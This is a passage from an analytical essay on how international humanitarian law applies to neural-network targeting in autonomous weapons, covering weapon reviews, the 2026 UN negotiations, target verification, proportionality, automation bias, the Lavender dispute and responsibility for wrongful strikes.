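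Armies already rely on dogs and soldiers whose minds nobody can inspect. Wood compares an opaque weapon to a combat dog. A handler who has trained with a dog for a long time can often predict what it will do without being able to list the causes of its behaviour. Wood says he can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, while a stranger would notice only that it was sniffing. He thinks armies should likewise give each AI system, or small group of systems, a dedicated handler who takes part in its training.

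Handlers would probably help, especially in noticing when a system behaves oddly. But the comparison with dog handlers has limits. Unlike a dog, a network can change overnight, because a software update can alter its errors and make part of the handler's experience obsolete. An army can also copy one network into 1,000 robots before anyone has learned how it behaves. And a network may make mistakes that no handler would think to watch for, since people don't have thousands of years of experience with networks as they do with dogs.

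Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imagined soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls negative emotions. Real soldiers are subject to bias, fear and physical limits. He considers it only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with IHL better than soldiers do.

This suggests a standard that reviewers could test. An army could show the same recorded encounters to soldiers and to the network. If the soldiers wrongly choose to fire in one encounter out of 500, reviewers would need about 1,500 trials without a failure to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the network's error rate is no higher, which is far more practical than 30,000 trials. Soldiers watching a screen are not under fire, so the army would have to make the test stressful enough for their errors to be realistic.

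A network with the same error rate as soldiers could still make worse errors. A soldier may fire at a van that fails to stop at night, while the network fires at an ambulance in daylight. Even a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would not pass automatically, because an Article 36 review determines whether using it would violate the law, not whether it outperforms a person. Heller's prediction is plausible for some tasks, but it doesn't show how well a particular weapon works now.

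### When a changed network needs a new review

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and an old weapon can count as new if it changes enough. Buchan says the change must be material, so making an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not require another review, but modifying defensive software to pursue attackers into their own networks would. British policy, as published in 2016, requires another review after any change in a system's use or capability. The ICRC requires one when a modification alters a weapon's function or affects what it does, including when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets.

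A small change to a neural network can matter to the legal review. Suppose one version mislabels 500 of 10,000 test vehicles and a retrained version mislabels 400. The retrained version may have corrected 300 old mistakes and made 200 new ones. If most of the new mistakes are tractors labelled as military carriers, the weapon has become more dangerous even though its classifier is more accurate overall. Reviewers therefore need to compare the two versions case by case.

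These tests suggest the following answers for the valley robot.

| Change | New review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A lighter battery | Probably not | The robot selects targets as before |
| Retraining with new images | Yes | Any label may change |
| Compressing the network to fit a smaller computer | Yes | Accuracy may fall even without retraining |
| Lowering the firing threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 | Yes | The robot will act on less certain labels |
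| Moving the robot from a dry valley to snowy mountains | Yes, unless the earlier review covered snow | The same network will receive different images |
| A new treaty that restricts such weapons | Yes | The state's legal obligations have changed |

A new review can sometimes build on the previous one. If only the classifier has been retrained, reviewers could rerun the earlier tests, add new cases and examine the differences.

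A network that keeps learning during a mission is much harder to review, because the reviewers must approve both the current network and every version it might become before the next review. If 100 robots learn separately for a week, the army may have 100 different classifiers. Testing each one in 30,000 trials would take three million trials, and the robots would have changed again before the testers finished.

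Engineers could restrict what the robots learn. A robot might adjust its aim for wind without being able to change which vehicles count as targets. Reviewers could then approve the limits of the learning instead of each result, although they would have to verify that the software enforces those limits. It would be safer for the robots to collect data while engineers retrain one network at a base, test it and submit it for review before sending it to the robots. This is slower, and an army may be reluctant to wait if the enemy changes its camouflage every few days.

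Buchan rejects the view, held by some states and scholars, that AI weapons need continuous review. For a frozen network, he is probably right about the legal duty, although regular checks would still be prudent because the battlefield changes. For a network that learns in the field, his own test could require reviews so often that they would be almost continuous. Wood leaves such networks out of his defence of opaque systems because he thinks they can be much less predictable.

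### The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons outright, and it bases much of its case on existing law. Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. A separate rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks with otherwise lawful weapons. In Buchan's example, a soldier who hears a rustle in a wood and blindly fires a lawful rifle into it probably makes an indiscriminate attack. The same shot probably isn't indiscriminate if there is intelligence that the enemy is about to attack from that wood.

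The ICRC believes opacity can make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. It considers this likely for weapons that learn after activation and for some swarms, whose many interacting machines may behave as a group in ways nobody programmed. The ICRC doubts that probabilistic predictions would let a commander direct these weapons as the law requires.

A weapon is not unlawful merely because its effects are probabilistic, since artillery shells also scatter around their aim point. The ICRC asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects. Gunners know roughly how scatter grows with range and wind, but a network's error rate may jump when the ground changes colour. The ICRC's argument is much stronger when nobody can predict where such jumps will occur.

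The ICRC cites landmines as a precedent for a ban. States restricted them in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, but most then judged these rules inadequate and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. States banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle. The ICRC thinks rigorous legal reviews should already lead to many of the limits it proposes, but it does not consider reviews a substitute for a treaty, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires.

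Israel regards legal reviews as the best instrument for regulating such weapons, and the United States and Russia oppose binding new rules. Reviews have an advantage over a general ban because reviewers can judge a particular weapon in its intended setting. A badly drafted ban could prohibit an opaque but well-tested system that protects a ship from missiles. But the case for relying on national reviews is weak while so few states are known to conduct them and outsiders can rarely examine the results.

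A ban on weapons that are too unpredictable would still require reviews, because someone would have to decide which weapons it covers. In most states, that would be the same officials who conduct legal reviews now. To make much difference, a treaty would have to specify the evidence these officials need, such as tests in the intended terrain and a record of every failed version.

### The negotiations in 2026

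In 2026, the UN's group of governmental experts considered a draft report on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft prohibited the use of these weapons if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. It also called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but objected that it did not ban weapons that target people and had dropped an earlier provision limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

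The group agreed on its final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch reported that the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability had been removed by then. Their removal doesn't change existing law, so parties to Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons, and weapons indiscriminate by nature remain unlawful. But reviewers lost what could have become an agreed list of properties to check. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) adds that the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it should be binding.

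Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported that by August more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged the convention's parties to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want.

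The parties met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Most supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

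The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a binding protocol is one option. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity to start negotiations immediately. If the group recommends a protocol in 2028, the parties would still have to adopt it, and it would bind only the states that join.

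## Legal judgement during an attack and responsibility afterwards

Legal reviewers approve a type of weapon, but the rules on attacks apply every time an army uses it. Someone still has to verify that a particular vehicle is a lawful target and judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If a neural network does part of this work and makes a fatal mistake, investigators have to find out why and whether anyone is to blame.

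### What it takes to verify a target

Under Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts. Attackers must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target meets the legal definition of a military objective, and confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one they assessed, which Sari calls individuation.

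When NATO plans a strike in advance, analysts compile a target folder, other staff check the intelligence, and a board then decides whether the target is lawful. The board may decide weeks before the strike, and it judges only the description in the folder. A headquarters may move out before the strike, so the duty to verify the target continues until then.

The law requires attackers to take care but does not expect them to be right every time. States disagree about how certain an attacker must be. In Sari's survey of military manuals, the United Kingdom gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would cause.

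By that standard, a robot should use different firing thresholds beside an empty quarry and beside a market. Engineers could program different thresholds, but someone would have to choose each one.

### Two weapons that share the work differently

Sari compares two simplified weapons. One is modelled on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto a radar that matches its library of hostile systems. The other is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that uses deep learning to recognise targets in camera images. An operator normally assigns each SPICE-250 a particular target, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for several types of target and chooses among them.

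| Part of the duty | Radar-hunting weapon | Image-recognising weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon searches for signals | People supply the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon compares signals | People set the required confidence; the network scores each object |
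| Legal characterisation | People decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People decide in advance which types of vehicle are military objectives |
| Picking out the actual target | The weapon selects a radar | The weapon classifies, ranks and tracks objects, then confirms one |

For both weapons, people make the legal characterisation, but only for a category of target. The radar-hunting weapon then applies it fairly directly, because the signal that identifies a hostile radar also places it in the category. The image-recognising weapon relies on learned features, such as a vehicle's outline, that are only correlated with being a military vehicle. It must also track the same object until impact.

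Sari counts comparing a match with a threshold as assessing reliability, but that is only part of the task. An intelligence analyst might also ask whether the lens was dirty, the information was old or the enemy had put out a decoy. A network could give a good decoy a confidence of 0.97, so a weapon would need separate checks for problems like these.

### Whether people can delegate a legal determination

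The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, and that for an autonomous weapon they must do so at activation, for every strike that might follow.

Sari argues that people cannot verify targets when they activate such a weapon, because the duty concerns the particular object about to be struck, and nobody yet knows which object that will be. If only people may make the determination, every weapon that selects its own targets is unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it wants to ban only some of these weapons. Sari therefore rejects the absolute rule against delegation. The Protocol requires people to verify targets, but does not say that they must perform every step themselves. It also requires them to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, and a weapon can apply that presumption by holding fire below a suitable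 confidence level.

The ICRC could reply that a commander can sometimes judge a whole group of objects without knowing which one the weapon will strike. If an army has sealed off a valley and only enemy armour can enter it, she can determine in advance that any vehicle there will be a military objective. This reply depends on strict limits on place, time and type of target, which the ICRC wants anyway. It doesn't work on a road with farm traffic, where the lawfulness of a strike depends on the robot telling a carrier from a tractor, so the robot is doing part of the verification.

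Sari's position has limits too. If a person could feasibly verify the target more reliably than the machine, the duty generally requires the army to involve that person, unless the military disadvantage of the delay would clearly outweigh the added protection. An operator with a working radio link and several minutes to spare should therefore look at the carrier, while a ship's crew facing a missile seconds away may have to rely on software.

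The disagreement matters most for a well-tested weapon used where civilians are present. The ICRC would prohibit the weapon there, whereas Sari would allow it if it could verify targets as well as the law requires of people. Sari's approach fits the wording of the duty better, but it relies heavily on test results that outsiders can rarely examine.

### Whether opacity can itself break the law

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that using a fully opaque weapon could violate IHL even though no treaty mentions opacity. Before fielding a weapon, a state must know whether the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians. Before an attack, a commander must predict the harm it "may be expected" to cause. After a violation, the state must find the cause and prevent another. Opacity makes each duty harder to fulfil, and Kwik and Van Engers think complete opacity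 may make some impossible.

The argument about prediction is weaker for a network with frozen weights. Kwik and Van Engers accept that a commander does not need to trace the algorithm. Knowing how its inputs affect its outputs would probably be enough, and thorough testing can provide much of that knowledge without interpreting the weights. If the tests are inadequate, the breach is attacking without being able to predict the result. A weapon with readable rules can have the same problem. Kwik and Van Engers cite the Patriot battery that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Its operators did not know about weaknesses that its developers had failed to look for.

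The duty to investigate strengthens the argument, because a good test record does not explain a particular wrongful strike. Even so, investigators can feed altered images to a frozen network and see what changes its label. They could not do this if the weapon had kept learning in the field and its final version had been destroyed with the target.

Kwik and Van Engers recognise degrees of opacity and limit their conclusion to systems that offer no interpretability. An ordinary vehicle classifier probably falls outside that group if its weights are frozen, its inputs are recorded and it was tested in conditions that match the place of use. Their argument is much harder to answer if the records or the tests are missing.

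### Estimating harm and judging whether it is excessive

A neural network could help with proportionality by estimating how many civilians a strike would kill. The simplest estimate adds up the risk to each person near the target:

expected civilian deaths = Σ P(person i is a civilian) × P(person i is killed)

Suppose the robot detects three people near a carrier. Each has a 0.6 chance of being a civilian and a 0.5 chance of being killed, so the estimate is 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 expected civilian deaths. If the detector finds only 75 per cent of people, about four are probably present, and the estimate rises to 1.2. Indirect harm, such as the failure of a hospital's power supply, would need a separate model.

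A 1 per cent chance of killing 90 civilians in a cellar also gives an expected 0.9 deaths, but a commander might reasonably worry more about the cellar. The software should therefore report the range of possible outcomes as well as the expected number of deaths.

According to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and commanders treat the result as one source of information. A neural network might improve these estimates, for example by counting people in drone footage. Engineers could at least sometimes compare its predictions with the actual casualties.

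Whether 1.2 expected deaths were excessive depends on the military advantage, so a casualty count alone cannot settle the question. The robot's sensor data may not include the information needed to judge that advantage. A carrier guarding an empty depot may look exactly like one leading an assault on a bridge, and the ICRC notes that a strike on one radar may have to be judged as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system.

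The philosopher Robert Sparrow adds in *Robots and Respect* that an attacker must consider other ways of achieving the objective and whether another opportunity will come. In 2016 he found it hard to imagine a computer making such judgements without human-level general intelligence. His view now looks too pessimistic, since large language models can discuss all these factors and meet most of the legal constraints in written test scenarios. But disproportionate force was the most common violation in those tests, and a robot guarding a road would rarely know the wider battle plan.

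*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI is likely to make some of the vaguer parts of targeting law more objective. This seems plausible for casualty estimates, because two headquarters using the same model and data would get the same number. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection may gradually weaken if probabilities replace qualitative judgements. Both could happen, since the estimates might become more consistent while a limit of two expected deaths, which one commander chose for one operation, becomes a default that nobody questions.

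A number can also distract an officer from precautions. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* stresses that attackers must exhaust precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. An officer who reads "1.2 expected deaths, limit 2" may approve the strike without asking whether waiting five minutes would let everyone leave.

Sari points out that nobody can assess proportionality until the target is selected, and an autonomous weapon selects its target after activation. The weapon could send its data to an operator, who would make the judgement but slow the attack. It could also make the judgement itself, or break off the attack whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects that the strike might harm.

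Neural networks are best suited to the decision to break off an attack, because the network has to detect people but does not have to decide how many deaths are acceptable. The valley robot might hold fire whenever an unidentified person is within 150 metres of the target. It would then pass up many lawful shots, and Sari warns that such a rule would severely limit a weapon's usefulness. The rule would also fail if the network did not detect the person.

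### How well human approval works

An army could require a person to approve every strike, but automation bias may turn that person into a "rubber stamp". The ICRC describes this bias as a tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information calls it into question.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. These students responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events the aid failed to point out, compared with 97 per cent for students working without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

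Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task closer to targeting. Participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in images that were hard to classify, then decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed both their identification and their decision. In one experiment, a robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. In the other, participants trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

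Suppose, to illustrate the damage this could do, that an operator is right 80 per cent of the time and a useless adviser disagrees with half of her decisions at random. If she changes her mind in 60 per cent of those cases, her accuracy falls to 62 per cent. Participants in the study had made their own choice before the robot gave its opinion, so asking operators to do the same would not be enough protection, though it would at least record when they changed their minds.

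People can retain an AI's biases after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes three experiments in which people worked with an AI that made systematic errors. In the third, those who had used the AI kept making the same errors without it. An operator who returns to working alone may therefore be a poor check on the system that influenced her judgement.

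However, in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, people who received advice from a robot often questioned its understanding of morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. These are the participants' own accounts, and people do not always know what has influenced them. They may also distrust a computer's moral judgement but trust it to recognise a truck, and misidentifying a target is enough to cause a wrongful strike.

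An army could directly measure how carefully operators check recommendations by secretly adding known mistakes to them. An operator who approves 99 per cent of recommendations may have an excellent system, or she may have stopped checking. The share of planted mistakes she catches would distinguish the two.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegations of rubber-stamping concern Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people as suspected fighters during the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. According to his article, the army knew that about 10 per cent of these identifications were wrong. That would mean about 3,700 errors, although a mark did not necessarily lead to an attack. Abraham also reported that officers often spent about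 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft accuses the people involved of "laundering algorithmic decisions".

The Israeli army rejected this account. In a statement published by The Guardian, it said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm.

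The officers are anonymous, and the army's statement describes its procedures but doesn't show how closely people followed them. Both accounts include human checks, so the important disagreement is about what those checks involved. The system's records might settle it if they show how long analysts kept each file open, which evidence they read and how many identifications they rejected.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed a legal review, and that the greater problem was the speed and scale at which the army used them to generate targets. That speed also limits what better explanations could have achieved. If the report of 20-second checks is right, an officer would not have had time to read one, let alone test it against other intelligence.

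### Reconstructing a wrongful strike

If the valley robot labelled a tractor and trailer "armoured personnel carrier, 0.91", fired and killed two farmers, investigators would need several kinds of record.

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Original camera and radar data | Whether a person could have recognised the tractor | What was happening outside the sensors' view |
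| The exact network weights, software version and settings | Whether the same data produce the same label, and which changes alter it | Whether anyone knew about the weakness |
| Time-stamped outputs from each module | Whether the error began in the classifier, the map or the permission check | Why the classifier chose its label |
| The operator's screen, messages and commands | What information the operator had and when | What the operator noticed or believed |
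| Test results, review conditions and mission orders | Which weaknesses people had found and whom they had warned | Whether the same weakness caused this strike |

Keeping the sensor data is practical for a robot that returns to base. A thermal camera that records 640 by 512 pixels 30 times a second, with two bytes per pixel, produces about 20 megabytes a second. A six-hour patrol would fill about 425 gigabytes, but the minute before each shot would fill only 1.2 gigabytes. A missile that destroys itself would have to transmit its records first. Sending that minute of video over a link of 10 megabits a second would take about 16 minutes, while sending only the image used for the final label would take half a second.

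Investigators also need the version of the network that the robot was using when it fired. If engineers have updated it since, the new version might label the same image "tractor, 0.95", and the log would look wrong. Even the right version may give slightly different scores on different hardware, which matters if the original score was just above the robot's threshold.

Once investigators can reproduce the label, they can change parts of the image to see what caused it. If removing the trailer changes the label to "tractor", the trailer was one cause. They can then check whether earlier tests included tractors with trailers. A frozen network may be easier to investigate than a soldier, because a soldier cannot repeat the same decision with one detail changed.

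As Kwik and Van Engers explain, the state then has to correct the fault or withdraw the weapon, and the correction should cover every system that uses the same algorithm. An army with 1,000 copies of the robot has reason to suspect the same fault in all of them after the first strike on a tractor.

### Proving intent, recklessness and command responsibility

Finding the technical cause does not show that anyone committed a crime. By default, the International Criminal Court can convict a person only if they intended a result or knew that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Kwik and Van Engers warn that an opaque network makes it easier for a defendant to say he could not have known what it would do.

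They illustrate this with the trader Michael Coscia, whose programs misled other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. A US appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for such programs. If he had only told a learning system to maximise profit and it had discovered this tactic, his intent would have been much harder to prove. Likewise, an officer who orders engineers to label every truck as a target leaves evidence of intent, however opaque the resulting network is, but an officer who rewards a network for destroying more vehicles may get the same behaviour without intending it.

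Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The robot's mistake could lead to quite different conclusions about it:

| What investigators find | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The commander had read a ban on using the robot during the harvest and ignored it | Strong evidence of recklessness |
| The manufacturer found the weakness but concealed it | Little evidence against the commander, but possible liability for the manufacturer |
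| Nobody tested the robot on tractors with trailers | Possibly negligence, but perhaps no individual who knew of the risk |

The network's calculation is the same in all three cases. The evidence about what people knew comes from emails, test reports and orders. The network's opacity matters here mainly because it makes the third case more likely, since nobody could have found the weakness by reading the weights.

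Courts also differ on whether recklessness is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for unlawful attacks on civilians, while the International Criminal Court's default rule is stricter. Causation is another problem if the enemy contributed to the error, for instance by disguising carriers as farm vehicles. Kwik and Van Engers think it would be easier to hold a commander responsible if she knew, or should have known, that such a disguise could cause a fatal mistake.

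Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander may be liable if she knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit a robot's actions, because a robot cannot commit a crime. A court would normally judge the officer who activated the robot on her own conduct. Her superior might be liable if operators committed crimes with the robot and he ignored reports of them.

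Missing records would usually help the accused, because the prosecution has to prove its case. An army that does not keep logs therefore makes its own members harder to convict, whether or not it means to.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that we may be unable to fairly hold anyone responsible for some killings by autonomous weapons. The designers built the machine to make its own choices, the commander could not control those choices, and punishing the machine would make no sense. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

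The argument is most persuasive for a machine that acts on something like its own reasons. A frozen classifier that confuses tractors with carriers is closer to a faulty component, and it is natural to blame people who knowingly install such a component. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and argues that the case against autonomous weapons rests on an incoherent assumption and that these weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Sparrow himself later accepted in *Robots and Respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, though he still supports a ban.

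Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility. For the valley robot, engineers could be responsible for the tests, reviewers for the conditions of use and the commander for where she sent it. This works well if one of them did their job badly, but if each made a small, understandable error, there may be nobody who deserves much blame for the two deaths.

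Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. With Arkin's responsibility advisor, an operator does something similar by typing their name before a mission. The proposal makes more sense for a general, who could refuse to sign until the army provided the robot's error rates, than for a junior operator under orders. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty of a crime, and a court would still ask what the general did and knew.

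State responsibility does not require finding a guilty individual. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable, where appropriate, to pay compensation for violations. This could cover the case in which nobody tested the robot on tractors with trailers. The farmers' families would still face serious obstacles. The state could argue that it had taken all feasible precautions, and it would hold most of the records needed to show otherwise. Foreign states are also often immune from lawsuits in national courts.

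Compensation would not fully answer Sparrow, who wants someone to bear responsibility for the deaths. But his condition, applied strictly, would also count against ordinary wars, in which soldiers sometimes kill civilians through honest and reasonable mistakes. Unlike a soldier's mistake, which may never happen again, a network's mistake stays in every copy until engineers correct it. Even if nobody was to blame for the first tractor, an officer who knows about it and sends the same robots out during the next harvest can hardly claim that nobody is to blame for a second.
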